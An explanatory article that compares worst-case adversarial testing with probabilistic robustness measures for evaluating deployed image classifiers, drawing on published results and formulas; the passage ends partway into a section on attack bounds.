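# Distributional or worst-case robustness: how to evaluate deployed vision models

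## What the two kinds of evaluation measure

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns a label such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign". The usual measure of its quality is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly. Images from deployed cameras contain noise, blur and compression artifacts, and someone may deliberately tamper with the scene. Robustness is the ability to keep giving the right label when the input changes a little.

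Assessors measure robustness in two main ways. In worst-case evaluation, an algorithm searches the changes the assessor allows to an image, and the model fails on that image if any change that makes it wrong is found. In distributional evaluation, the assessor draws changes at random from a stated distribution and estimates how often, or how badly, the model fails. Worst-case testing has been the norm in research for years. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that it is often unnecessary for models in benign surroundings, where it is enough to keep the risk of failure below an acceptable level.

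The two tests can rank the same models in opposite orders, so an assessor has to decide how to weigh them. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) compared networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained one network to withstand most random perturbations. It kept the right label under at least 99% of random perturbations for 88.55% of the test images, but an attack algorithm cut its accuracy to 0.71%. They trained another network on the output of an attack algorithm, and it scored 82.32% on the random test and 47.07% under attack. Which network is safer to install depends on what will happen to the images it receives.

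### Adversarial examples and the two testing traditions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started from a correctly classified image and looked for the smallest change that would make the network output a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Because the exact answer is hard to compute, they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the wrong label (loss is a number that grows as the output fits a given label less well). This worked on every image they tried, with changes that a person could hardly see.

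The same paper contains an early comparison of searching with random sampling. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes found by search with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits.

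Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple reason why chosen changes to an image affect a classifier more than random ones. Take a classifier that computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If an attacker raises every value with a positive weight by a small amount ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε, the sum rises by εmn. Random shifts mostly cancel, so with weights of equal size, a random pattern of +ε and −ε typically moves the sum by only about εm√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the chosen pattern moves the sum roughly 55 times as far as a typical random one, even though both change every value by ε.

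Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though more complicated than a weighted sum, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the loss changes with each pixel, then shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. After one such step, a network trained to read handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of them.

Worst-case testing became a standard once *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov et al., 2017) supplied a stronger attack and a common formula. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the gradient step many times and pulls the image back inside the allowed range after each step. The formula defines robust training as minimising the highest loss an attacker can cause. The paper's best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against PGD. *RobustBench* (Croce,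 Andriushchenko et al., 2020) then introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), papers on new robust models now usually report clean accuracy and accuracy under a standard attack. For the most common kind of perturbation, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in its survey has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack.

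Researchers developed tests without an attacker alongside adversarial ones. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) describe earlier studies that broke Google's Cloud Vision service with simple impulse noise and compared people with networks on blurred and noisy pictures. Their own benchmark, ImageNet-C, averages a model's errors over 15 kinds of corruption, including fog and motion blur.

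Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied the averaging idea to the small perturbations that attack researchers study. They objected that finding a counterexample in a yes-or-no search still leaves the assessor with no idea how robust the network is. A network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car will almost certainly have some counterexample, and the manufacturer must decide whether to release it anyway. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a similar idea called "probabilistic robustness", arguing that real-world inputs come from distributions that no adversary controls.

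### Perturbation sets, perturbation distributions and scores

In this section, x is an image, y is its true label, f is the classifier and δ is a perturbation, so x + δ is the altered image. The perturbation set Δ contains every δ that an evaluation allows. Most researchers use a norm ball, which contains all perturbations up to a fixed size, called the radius. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the common CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, which allows a big change to a few pixels if the others change very little. Croce and colleagues note that researchers choose the radius so that the true label stays the same throughout the set. Without that condition, a model could be right to change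 its answer.

The set carries no information about which changes are likely. For that the assessor needs a perturbation distribution, r, which is often uniform over the ball and sometimes Gaussian. The two kinds of evaluation then correspond to two formulas, where L is the loss:

Worst-case loss = average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Expected loss = average over (x, y) of [ average over δ drawn from r of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

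Now let L be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The inner maximum is 1 as soon as one perturbation in Δ fools the model, and the inner average is the probability of an error. Subtracting from 1 turns these errors into success rates. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after an attack has searched Δ. Probabilistic robustness, or PR, belongs in the first place to a single image:

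PR(x) = probability, for δ drawn from r, that f(x + δ) = y

Webb and colleagues define this quantity using a margin, which is the model's highest score for any wrong label minus its score for the right one. An error occurs where the margin is zero or more, and the error probability is the weight that r places on that region. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) uses the same construction and defines PR as one minus the error probability. Zhao contrasts this single statistical question with three from worst-case work: whether a failing perturbation exists in the ball, how large the ball can grow before one appears, and which perturbation in it raises the loss most.

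The maximum loss over a set of perturbations is never smaller than the average loss over the same set. So if an attack finds a misclassified perturbation whenever one exists, adversarial accuracy is a lower bound on PR, averaged over all test images, for every distribution on Δ. High PR does not imply high adversarial accuracy, as shown by the network that scored 88.55% on random draws and 0.71% under attack. Exact adversarial accuracy is intractable to compute in general, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Published figures are therefore upper bounds on adversarial accuracy and may not be lower bounds on PR. Tail measures, such as the average loss over the worst 1% of draws, lie between the maximum and the average.

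To score a whole model, researchers combine the PR values of many images in one of two ways. Average PR is the mean of these values. ProbAcc(ρ), which Robey and colleagues introduced, is the share of images whose PR is at least 1 − ρ, where the assessor sets the tolerance ρ. At a tolerance of 0.01, an image passes if the model is right on at least 99% of draws. High values on some images can offset low values on others in average PR, whereas ProbAcc counts an image just below the threshold as a failure.

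Published PR scores and adversarial accuracy can be computed over different sets of images, which means they aren't directly comparable. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, computes both PR scores only over images that the model classifies correctly before perturbation, but computes adversarial accuracy over the whole test set. In its results, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has an average PR of 97.64% under uniform noise of radius 0.03 and an adversarial accuracy of 0% under AutoAttack.

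The denominator can even reverse a ranking. At a tolerance of 0.01, a PRBench network with PGD adversarial training has a ProbAcc of 98.01%, ahead of the 94.9% for a network that trained on uniform noise. But the PGD network has a clean accuracy of only 83.83%, against 94.17%. Multiply ProbAcc by clean accuracy, and the PGD network is dependably right on about 82% of all test images, the noise-trained one on about 89%. (The 82% is close to the 82.32% that Robey and colleagues, who count every image, report for PGD training.)

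Zhang and colleagues defend their count by arguing that a model that keeps getting an image wrong has shown no meaningful robustness. This is a good objection to the definition of PR in Zhao's overview, which counts any unchanged prediction as a success, correct or not. It has less force against a formula that requires the prediction to match the true label y, because an image the model keeps getting wrong already scores 0. For someone choosing a model to install, the figure over all images seems more useful.

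### Two images, two verdicts

Suppose a model classifies unaltered images A and B correctly. Within the perturbation set, one perturbation in a million makes the model fail on A, and 30% of perturbations make it fail on B.

| Image | Perturbations that cause an error | Worst-case result | PR | Passes ProbAcc at tolerance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000,000 | fail | 0.999999 | yes |
| B | 30% | fail | 0.70 | no |

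If an attack finds both weaknesses, the model's adversarial accuracy is 0%. The model's average PR is about 0.85 and its ProbAcc is 50%. A and B count as equally bad in worst-case evaluation, and they may well be if an attacker can follow the gradient to the one failing perturbation. If the only threat is sensor noise that follows the distribution, B is far more urgent.

On a third image, C, no allowed perturbation causes an error. Worst-case evaluation distinguishes C from A, but their PR values are almost the same, at 1 for C and 0.999999 for A. An assessor who tried 1,000 random perturbations of A would see no failures about 99.9% of the time, and so could not tell it from C. A failure rate of one in a million can still matter, because a camera that takes 30 frames a second produces a million frames in a little over nine hours.

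PR also depends on the distribution r. If r put more weight on the part of the set where A fails, A's PR would drop, but its worst-case result would not change.

Adversarial accuracy is called a worst-case measure, but it takes the worst case only over perturbations and then averages over images. If it also took the worst case over images, a single misclassified test image would reduce any model's score to zero. In the formula of Mądry and colleagues, the maximum is inside the average, so the attacker chooses a new perturbation for each image and every image counts equally. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the minimum over perturbations outside the probability of a correct answer, which, read literally, would force the attacker to use one perturbation for all images. Attack benchmarks compute the per-image version. A score of 75.28% therefore means that, for about three-quarters of the test images,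 the attack found no perturbation that caused an error. Those may not be the images that matter in use.

Both kinds of evaluation rely on the test images as a sample of the inputs the model will receive. They differ only in how they treat the perturbations around each image.

### Three meanings of "distributional robustness"

Researchers use "distributional robustness" to mean at least three different things. Only one of them, average performance over perturbations, is the alternative to worst-case testing. The assessor fixes a single distribution of perturbations and measures how the model performs under it, with PR as the main score.

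In the optimisation literature the phrase means almost the opposite. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, start from the distribution P₀ that generates the data and consider a whole family 𝒫 of distributions near it. They then take the worst expected loss in the family:

maximum over P in 𝒫 of [ average over (x, y) drawn from P of L(f(x), y) ]

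Their family is a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution within a set Wasserstein distance of P₀. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that the examples in one must move to match the other. An adversary picks a distribution from the ball, and the model's loss is averaged over that distribution.

Bai, He and colleagues (2025) show how close distributional robustness is to robustness against ordinary attacks in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. If the limit on the size of a change applies to each image separately, the adversary can perturb every image within a fixed ball, as in an ordinary attack. If the limit applies to the average over all images, the adversary can make smaller changes to images the model already gets wrong and larger changes to those far from the decision boundary. This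 kind of distributional robustness is therefore worst-case robustness against an adversary with more freedom.

The phrase can also refer to distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is later used on. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) uses it in this sense. The paper studies why OpenAI's CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, stay unusually accurate on images from new sources. Its experiments rule out the size of the training set, the use of language and the loss function as explanations, and suggest that the choice of training images is responsible. This kind of robustness involves no perturbation set, because the later images are new photographs rather than altered copies of the training images. A model's PR around CIFAR-10 images therefore doesn't show how well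 it will perform on images from another source.

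## The case for distributional evaluation

Advocates of distributional evaluation accept that attacks find adversarial examples. But they argue that many people who run a vision model need to know how often it will fail, which an attack doesn't measure. They also object to the performance a model loses when its developers prepare it for the worst case.

### How robust is an imperfect network?

Webb and colleagues object to yes-or-no searches and, for the same reason, to a finer worst-case measure, the distance from an image to the nearest input that fools the network. That distance reveals little about how common such inputs are. Two networks may both make their nearest error at a distance of 3/255, but PR distinguishes them if one fails on a thousandth of the perturbations within 8/255 and the other on a third.

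This argument is hard to dispute for a single image but weaker for a whole model, because adversarial accuracy is already a graded score, and an assessor can add detail by repeating the attack at several radii. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) reply that this score measures the wrong thing, because it credits a model for each image on which it resists every perturbation, however badly it does on the rest. They imagine a network that diagnoses disease from medical scans, where noise varies with each hospital's equipment. The network resists every perturbation on 80% of scans, but random noise often fools it on the other 20%. They would prefer a network that resists 95% of random perturbations overall, even if it resists every perturbation on far fewer scans.

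Whether they are right depends on the first network's PR on its weak scans. If that PR is p, the network's average PR is 0.80 + 0.20p, which is below 0.95 only when p is below 0.75.

Their CIFAR-10 experiments include a real case of the same kind. They trained networks in four ways and tested each on clean images, under uniform noise of two strengths, and against PGD. The weaker noise has a radius of about 8/255, and the stronger noise has a radius about three times as large.

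| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, weaker noise | Accuracy, stronger noise | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 89.4% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| Weaker noise | 92.2% | 92.4% | 76.0% | 0.2% |
| Stronger noise | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.9% | 3.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.1% | 88.1% | 86.1% | 40.1% |

An operator who expected only the weaker noise and chose by accuracy under PGD would have picked the adversarially trained network, which ties for last on that noise. Under the stronger noise, that network is far better than the ordinary one. Anyone who expects random noise should therefore measure performance on that noise directly. This is a good reason to add a distributional score, but it justifies dropping the worst-case score only if nobody will attack the network.

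### Acceptable risk

Webb and colleagues also argue that most applications tolerate some risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of failure is below a threshold. Mangal and colleagues add that the inputs near an image are not equally likely, and that an error on a very unlikely one may be acceptable. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, point to aviation, where safety certification already requires the probability of a violation to stay below a nonzero threshold.

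An adversarial accuracy of 47% is hard to use under such a rule. It means the model fails on at least 53% of images if a capable attacker tampers with all of them, but we can infer very little from it about the failure rate without an attacker.

The argument holds only if the probabilities stay fixed. An attacker who knows of a one-in-a-million perturbation can use it every time, so its natural frequency no longer matters. Mangal and colleagues limit their proposal to non-malicious settings for this reason, and grant that robustness to every nearby input might make sense under certain threat models.

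The threshold also has to come from the application. According to Zhang and Sun, researchers have treated failure on anywhere from 1% to 50% of perturbations as acceptable. For a camera running at 30 frames a second with fresh noise in each frame, a 1% tolerance would allow a wrong label about every three seconds. That might be acceptable in a system that combines many frames, but not in one that brakes on a single frame. The acceptable-risk argument supports measuring robustness as a probability, but not the particular tolerances in the research literature.

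### Security scores and safety scores

Zhao applies the same idea, proposing to use adversarial scores to support claims about a system's security and PR to support claims about its safety and reliability. Reliability engineers measure failures per unit of time for systems that run continuously, such as flight control software, and the probability of failure per demand for systems that wait for a signal, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. Standards such as IEC 61508 and DO-178C set acceptable risk according to how critical the system is. Because PR is a probability, it can be used in reliability calculations, although Zhao considers how to do this rigorously an open problem.

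Safety and security overlap, since someone who tampers with a road sign breaches security and may also cause a crash. A safety argument can therefore rest on PR alone only where the assessor has grounds to rule out tampering. Zhao comes close to calling for PR to replace worst-case evaluation, but mainly for large models in benign environments.

### The price of resisting every perturbation

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. To resist every perturbation of an image up to a given size, a network has to keep its decision boundary, the surface where its predicted label changes, farther than that from the image. Where images of two classes lie close together, a boundary that keeps this distance from most of them may misclassify some of them, even unaltered.

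Adversarial training can greatly reduce clean accuracy. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang and colleagues measured the clean accuracy of ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10. It was 93.75% with ordinary training and 82.00% with PGD adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the figures were 74.61% and 54.50%.

Robey and colleagues avoided nearly all of this loss. Their network, trained to resist most perturbations, reached 93.82% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 94.38% for ordinary training and 84.38% for PGD training. But a method that aims at PR can also lower clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues propose a method that trains on adversarial examples and gives the most extreme ones less weight. Its clean accuracy was 82.44% on CIFAR-10 and 53.54% on CIFAR-100, about the same as for PGD training. But its PR on CIFAR-10 under the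 heaviest noise they tested was 80.62%, against 77.03% for PGD training and 16.36% for ordinary training. A developer who needs robustness to heavy noise may have to accept lower clean accuracy.

Developers sacrifice accuracy on ordinary inputs only when they train for adversarial accuracy or choose between models by it. Running an attack on a finished model does not reduce its accuracy. The trade-off is therefore a reason not to make the worst-case score the target, but it does not justify leaving that score unmeasured.

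### Most perturbations instead of all

Robey and colleagues also proved how much of the accuracy lost to robustness can be recovered when a classifier must resist only a share 1 − ρ of perturbations. Their first theorem covers a case that can be solved exactly. A linear classifier separates two Gaussian classes centred on μ and −μ, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Perturbations are uniform over an ℓ2 ball whose radius ε is smaller than ‖μ‖, the distance from the origin to each centre.

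If a point is close to the boundary, the boundary cuts a cap off the ball around it, and the perturbations in the cap cause errors. The point passes if the cap holds no more than a fraction ρ of the ball, so it must lie at least some distance v from the boundary. To resist every perturbation, v must equal ε. To resist half of them, v can be 0. In between, v depends on the number of dimensions d, because a random perturbation moves a point only about ε/√d in any one direction. (The random shifts cancel, just as they did in the weighted sum of pixels that Goodfellow and colleagues analysed.) When the two classes are equally common, the lowest possible error is

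error = Φ(v − ‖μ‖)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Take ‖μ‖ = 2, ε = 1 and d = 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image:

| What the classifier must resist | Required distance v | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean accuracy) | 0 | 2.3% |
| 99% of perturbations | 0.042 | 2.5% |
| All but one in a million | 0.086 | 2.8% |
| Every perturbation | 1 | 15.9% |

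For any fixed ρ above zero, the gap between the best probabilistically robust error and the best clean error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, but at ρ = 0 the gap does not vanish.

It is easy to read too much into the theorem. When the classes are equally common, the boundary halfway between the clouds is best in all four rows, so a developer who prepares for the worst case gives up no clean accuracy. The error is higher only because the test is harder. When the classes are not equally common, the best boundaries differ. The 99% test is also easy to pass, because it requires only about a twenty-fourth of the distance that the full test requires. A classifier that is accurate on clean points therefore passes almost automatically, and its PR gives almost no information beyond its clean accuracy.

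PR is harder to achieve in real networks than in the theorem, and so more worth measuring. In Robey and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 94.38% clean accuracy but kept the right label under at least 99% of perturbations for only 79.17% of images.

The second theorem of Robey and colleagues concerns sample complexity, the number of training examples a learner needs to get close to the best classifier available to it. The theorem assumes that the perturbation distribution covers the whole perturbation set and has a density, as uniform noise does. For any small tolerance ρ₀, they construct a set of classifiers for which learning to resist every perturbation takes on the order of log₂(1/ρ₀) examples. If the learner may ignore a fraction ρ₀ of perturbations, a constant number is enough, as in ordinary learning. The difference grows without limit as ρ₀ shrinks, but slowly,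 since log₂(1/ρ₀) is only about 20 for a tolerance of one in a million. They constructed these classifiers to show the difference, so the theorem alone does not establish that it holds for neural networks.

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted PGD on 67.3% of training images but only 40.1% of test images. The gap between training and test images was at most about 8 points for clean accuracy and accuracy under noise. The larger gap under attack makes worst-case robustness hard to train for, but an assessor who attacks held-out images still measures the 40.1%.

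### An easier goal that can still defeat a learner

Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, proved a result that supports the opposite conclusion. A proper learning rule must return a classifier from the set it started with. The standard rule picks the one with the fewest errors on the training data. In ordinary classification, this rule succeeds, given enough data, whenever the set's VC dimension (the largest number of points its classifiers can label in every possible way) is finite.

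Raman and colleagues draw noise uniformly from a norm ball and score classifiers by the criterion behind ProbAcc, with tolerance ρ. For every ρ, they construct a set of classifiers that no proper rule can learn, even though its VC dimension is at most 1, about as simple as such sets get. The proof uses cases in which some classifier in the set is perfect. For any number of training examples, they can build a case where a proper rule has at least a one-in-seven chance of returning a classifier that fails on more than an eighth of inputs.

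This rules out the claim that ignoring a few perturbations always makes robust learning as easy as ordinary learning. It doesn't contradict Robey and colleagues, who showed only that some sets of classifiers are easier to learn under the relaxed goal.

Raman and colleagues show that a finite VC dimension is enough again if the loss changes gradually with the error probability instead of jumping at ρ. Average PR meets this condition, and so does a ramp loss, which rises in a straight line from 0, when no perturbation causes an error, to 1, when a fraction ρ of them do. But the number of examples in their guarantee grows at least as fast as the square of the loss's slope. For ρ = 0.01, the ramp is 100 times as steep as average PR, so the guarantee requires at least 10,000 times as many examples.

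The theorem weakens the claim that probabilistic robustness is easy to train for, but not the case for measuring it, because an assessor can compute ProbAcc for a finished model whether or not a learner could have optimised it.

### Ceilings and floors

Even a perfect classifier can't score 100% if some images are ambiguous. Zhang and Sun note that when people relabelled CIFAR-10, more than a third of the images received uncertain labels. The Bayes error is the error that no classifier can avoid. Worst-case robustness adds to it by requiring one label for a whole neighbourhood of images, some of which may belong to another class. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) derives an upper limit on worst-case accuracy from this effect.

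Zhang and Sun extended the result to probabilistic robustness. They proved that its ceiling lies between the ceilings for worst-case and clean accuracy, and that it never falls as the tolerance κ grows. Their proof uses the best possible classifier. If an input passes the probabilistic test under that classifier, it is also completely robust within a smaller ball. For ℓ∞ perturbations of radius ε in n dimensions,

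smaller radius = ε × (1 − (2κ)^(1/n))

With κ = 0.1 and the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the smaller radius is about 0.05% of ε. The classifier then has to satisfy the worst-case requirement only within a tiny ball, so the distributional ceiling is close to the one for clean accuracy. Zhang and Sun estimate that it is over 27% higher than the worst-case ceiling on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255.

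The formula also shows how little the probabilistic test guarantees. At that radius, the smaller ball spans about a thousandth of one step in pixel value, so it contains no other image that an ordinary 8-bit file could store.

The estimated ceiling is probably somewhat low. Zhang and Sun found that the training method of Robey and colleagues came within 0.2% of this ceiling, which puts the ceiling just under 91%. But Robey and colleagues reported 91.45% at the same tolerance and four times the radius. Estimating the ceiling requires the true probability of each label for each image, which nobody knows exactly.

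A bound from 2026 works from below. Zhang and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, state it in terms of the difference between two probability distributions, but most of the terms cancel and leave

PR ≥ 1 − (average loss over perturbations) / (smallest loss at which the network errs)

Under the usual cross-entropy loss, a network can err only if it gives the true label a probability of one half or less, which means a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.0069 therefore guarantees a PR of at least 99%, and developers can raise this guarantee by training the network to lower its average loss. This approach helps little with rare failures, because guaranteeing no more than one error in a million would require an average loss below 0.0000007.

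### Robustness beyond small perturbations

A broader argument is that adversarial examples are one extreme of distribution shift. Image models pick up any pattern that helps them on the training images, including detail that people can't see, and they fail when the pattern changes. Networks have reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using only high-frequency detail that looks plain grey to a person. On this view, researchers who study only tiny perturbations are working on one part of a larger problem, and they should work with those who study distribution shift.

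Adversarial training improves robustness to fine-grained changes in an image but can reduce robustness to smooth, large-scale ones. In one comparison, it cut accuracy on images with simulated fog from 85.7% to 55.3%.

This is strong evidence against using adversarial accuracy as a summary of robustness in general. It supports using a wider set of tests, such as the corruptions in ImageNet-C. It does not favour PR within a small ball, since random draws from that ball don't include fog either.

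### Complement or replacement

Most of the researchers who developed these scores do not propose dropping the worst-case test. Wang and colleagues write that their framework is "not a replacement for adversarial risk". In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues describe PR as a "practical complement" to adversarial robustness.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, also call the two complementary, and they criticise earlier work on PR for assuming a fixed and known perturbation distribution, which assessors rarely have. They instead consider a family of possible distributions and report the lowest PR that any of them gives. They prove that this score is at least the exact adversarial accuracy and at most the PR under any single distribution in the family. An unrestricted family includes distributions that put all their weight on one perturbation, so the score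 equals adversarial accuracy. A careful distributional evaluation therefore gets closer to a worst-case one when the assessor knows less about the perturbations a model will meet.

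## The case for worst-case evaluation

Assessors rarely know which perturbations a model will meet, and testing it against the worst ones reduces their need to know. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives three reasons to test this way: some systems face attackers, random tests miss rare failures, and people resist adversarial examples far better than machines do.

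### Attackers, rare failures and human ability

People attack a system when they gain from its errors. Carlini and colleagues mention filters for sexual images, ad blockers that inspect the pictures on a web page, and malware detectors. Even if errors are rare, the system isn't safe from someone who can search for a perturbation that causes one. This argument for worst-case evaluation is close to decisive for models that face such attackers. It doesn't show how many deployed vision models do, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that attackers have much financial motive to fool self-driving cars.

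Carlini and colleagues' argument about rare failures applies even without an attacker. If a system fails on one random draw in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but a search guided by the model's gradients may find it. They also argue that if a powerful adversary tries and fails to break the model, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't break it either.

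That inference does not work in reverse. When an attack succeeds, the assessor still needs to measure how often the model fails, because the weakness may be rare or common, as with images A and B in the earlier example.

Carlini and colleagues also treat robustness as a measure of progress towards human ability. Image classifiers come close to human accuracy on ordinary pictures, but an adversary can often push their accuracy far below that of random guessing with changes that would not mislead a person. They think this points to a fundamental difference in how people and machines decide, although they note that people who see a picture only briefly also fall for some adversarial examples.

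This reason matters more to researchers than to someone choosing a model to deploy, because a classifier can do its job reliably without processing images the way a person does. Greater robustness also may not make a model more human-like, judging by the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

### A guarantee without probabilities

If a camera's sensor ages and its noise changes, someone has to measure PR again. A worst-case guarantee covers every distribution on the perturbation set, so it still holds when the noise changes, as long as the noise stays inside the set.

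Ravi Mangal, who helped to propose probabilistic robustness in 2019, later co-wrote a defence of such guarantees. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, state the argument as a theorem (ℓp is the family of norms that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞). They define certified accuracy as the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which it also has a certificate. An adversary may then choose a different distribution of perturbations for each image, or a single perturbation, so long as everything stays within radius ε. Whatever the adversary chooses,

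accuracy on perturbed images ≥ certified accuracy on unperturbed images

The proof uses the earlier point that an average over perturbations can't be worse than the worst of them. A certificate guarantees that no perturbation within ε changes the model's label, so if the model classifies an image correctly and can certify it, it also classifies every perturbed version within ε correctly. The theorem also assumes that images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that the true label stays constant within ε of each image. Otherwise the original label might be wrong for a perturbed image.

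The theorem removes the need to assign probabilities to perturbations, but the bound, like PR, still depends on which unaltered images the model receives. The assessor must also choose the limits of the perturbation set, and the usual norms and radii are largely conventions.

A guarantee this broad can also be far too pessimistic for an operator who expects only random noise. For example, the PGD-trained network of Robey and colleagues did much better on random perturbations than on adversarial ones.

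### In defence of the norm ball

Critics say that a norm ball excludes the larger changes real attackers can make, yet assumes control over every pixel a model receives, which few attackers have. Mangal, Leino and colleagues acknowledge both complaints but reply that resisting tiny perturbations is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, because a change that a person can't see should not alter the label.

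Carlini and colleagues also think that a model that isn't robust within a norm ball will almost certainly not be robust to realistic attacks, though they concede that robustness within the ball does not imply robustness to those attacks. This is certain only if the realistic attacker can make every change in the ball. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't adjust the pixels of the sky, so a model could fail inside the ball and still classify the sign correctly with the sticker on it. Their claim therefore relies on a judgement about how networks tend to behave.

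Mangal, Leino and colleagues also argue that nobody can write down a formal rule for "looks the same to a person". Researchers could use a second network to judge whether two images look alike, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, and a proof that relied on the second one would be worthless. Distance under a norm is crude, but researchers can prove theorems about it. The same methods extend to some changes that don't form a norm ball of pixel values, such as rotations, where researchers can limit the angle instead.

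They add that norm-bounded robustness can bring other benefits, such as better transfer to new tasks and decisions that are easier to interpret. They also list robustness to unfamiliar data, but the evidence for this is mixed, since adversarial training lowered accuracy on foggy images.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues challenge the case for distributional evaluation most directly when they question whether worst-case robustness must reduce accuracy. They say that in standard datasets, images of different classes are always at least 2ε apart. If so, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust within ε. The accuracy that adversarially trained networks lose would then be due to a shortcoming of current training, and better methods might recover it.

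Zhang and Sun start from the opposite premise, that many CIFAR-10 images have no single certain label. Distances between images in a finite dataset can't show whether this is true, because a blurred picture may be ambiguous even if no other picture in the dataset is near it. A proof that a perfect classifier exists also doesn't show how to train one. Mangal, Leino and colleagues accept that such a classifier may need a larger network and may be hard to train in practice.

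### How a strong attack works

Before running an attack, an assessor writes down a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues require one even for research unrelated to security, because without it no experiment could disprove a claim of robustness. They also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, though the defender may keep a small secret that, like an encryption key, is easy to replace and hard to extract.

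Most attacks then follow the gradient. PGD starts at the image or at a random point near it and repeats one update:

next image = projection of [ current image + α × sign(gradient of the loss) ]

Here α sets the size of each step, and the projection moves any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the limit. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used a typical configuration of 20 steps from each of three random starting points, with α at a quarter of ε, and kept the worst result for each image.

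PGD can stall if the step size is wrong or the loss is badly shaped. AutoAttack, the suite behind RobustBench, reduces this risk by running four attacks in turn, as Croce and colleagues describe:

- The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises the usual cross-entropy loss.
- Another version of PGD maximises a loss based on the gaps between the model's output scores. Rescaling those scores doesn't affect it.
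- An attack called FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries changes and observes how the model's output responds.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break, so an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Combining attacks matters when they succeed on different images. If one attack breaks half of the images and another breaks the other half, the model has 50% adversarial accuracy against either one alone but 0% against both.

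A fixed suite of attacks can still fail against an unfamiliar defence, so Carlini and colleagues put most weight on adaptive attacks, which testers design for the model being tested. For example, if a defence rounds pixel values before classifying an image, the gradient of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. A tester can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, then check the resulting image on the real model. If a defence adds random noise, the tester can average the gradient over many draws.

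RobustBench avoids most of these cases by excluding models that generally have zero gradients, models with random components, and models that run an optimisation while classifying. Croce and colleagues say that such defences often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. RobustBench scores therefore compare only the models that remain. The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks when they reduce a model's accuracy more than AutoAttack does.

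### Attacks give upper bounds, certificates give lower bounds

An attack can miss perturbations that would have fooled the model, and weaker attacks miss more of them. The accuracy measured under an attack is therefore an upper bound on the model's worst-case accuracy.

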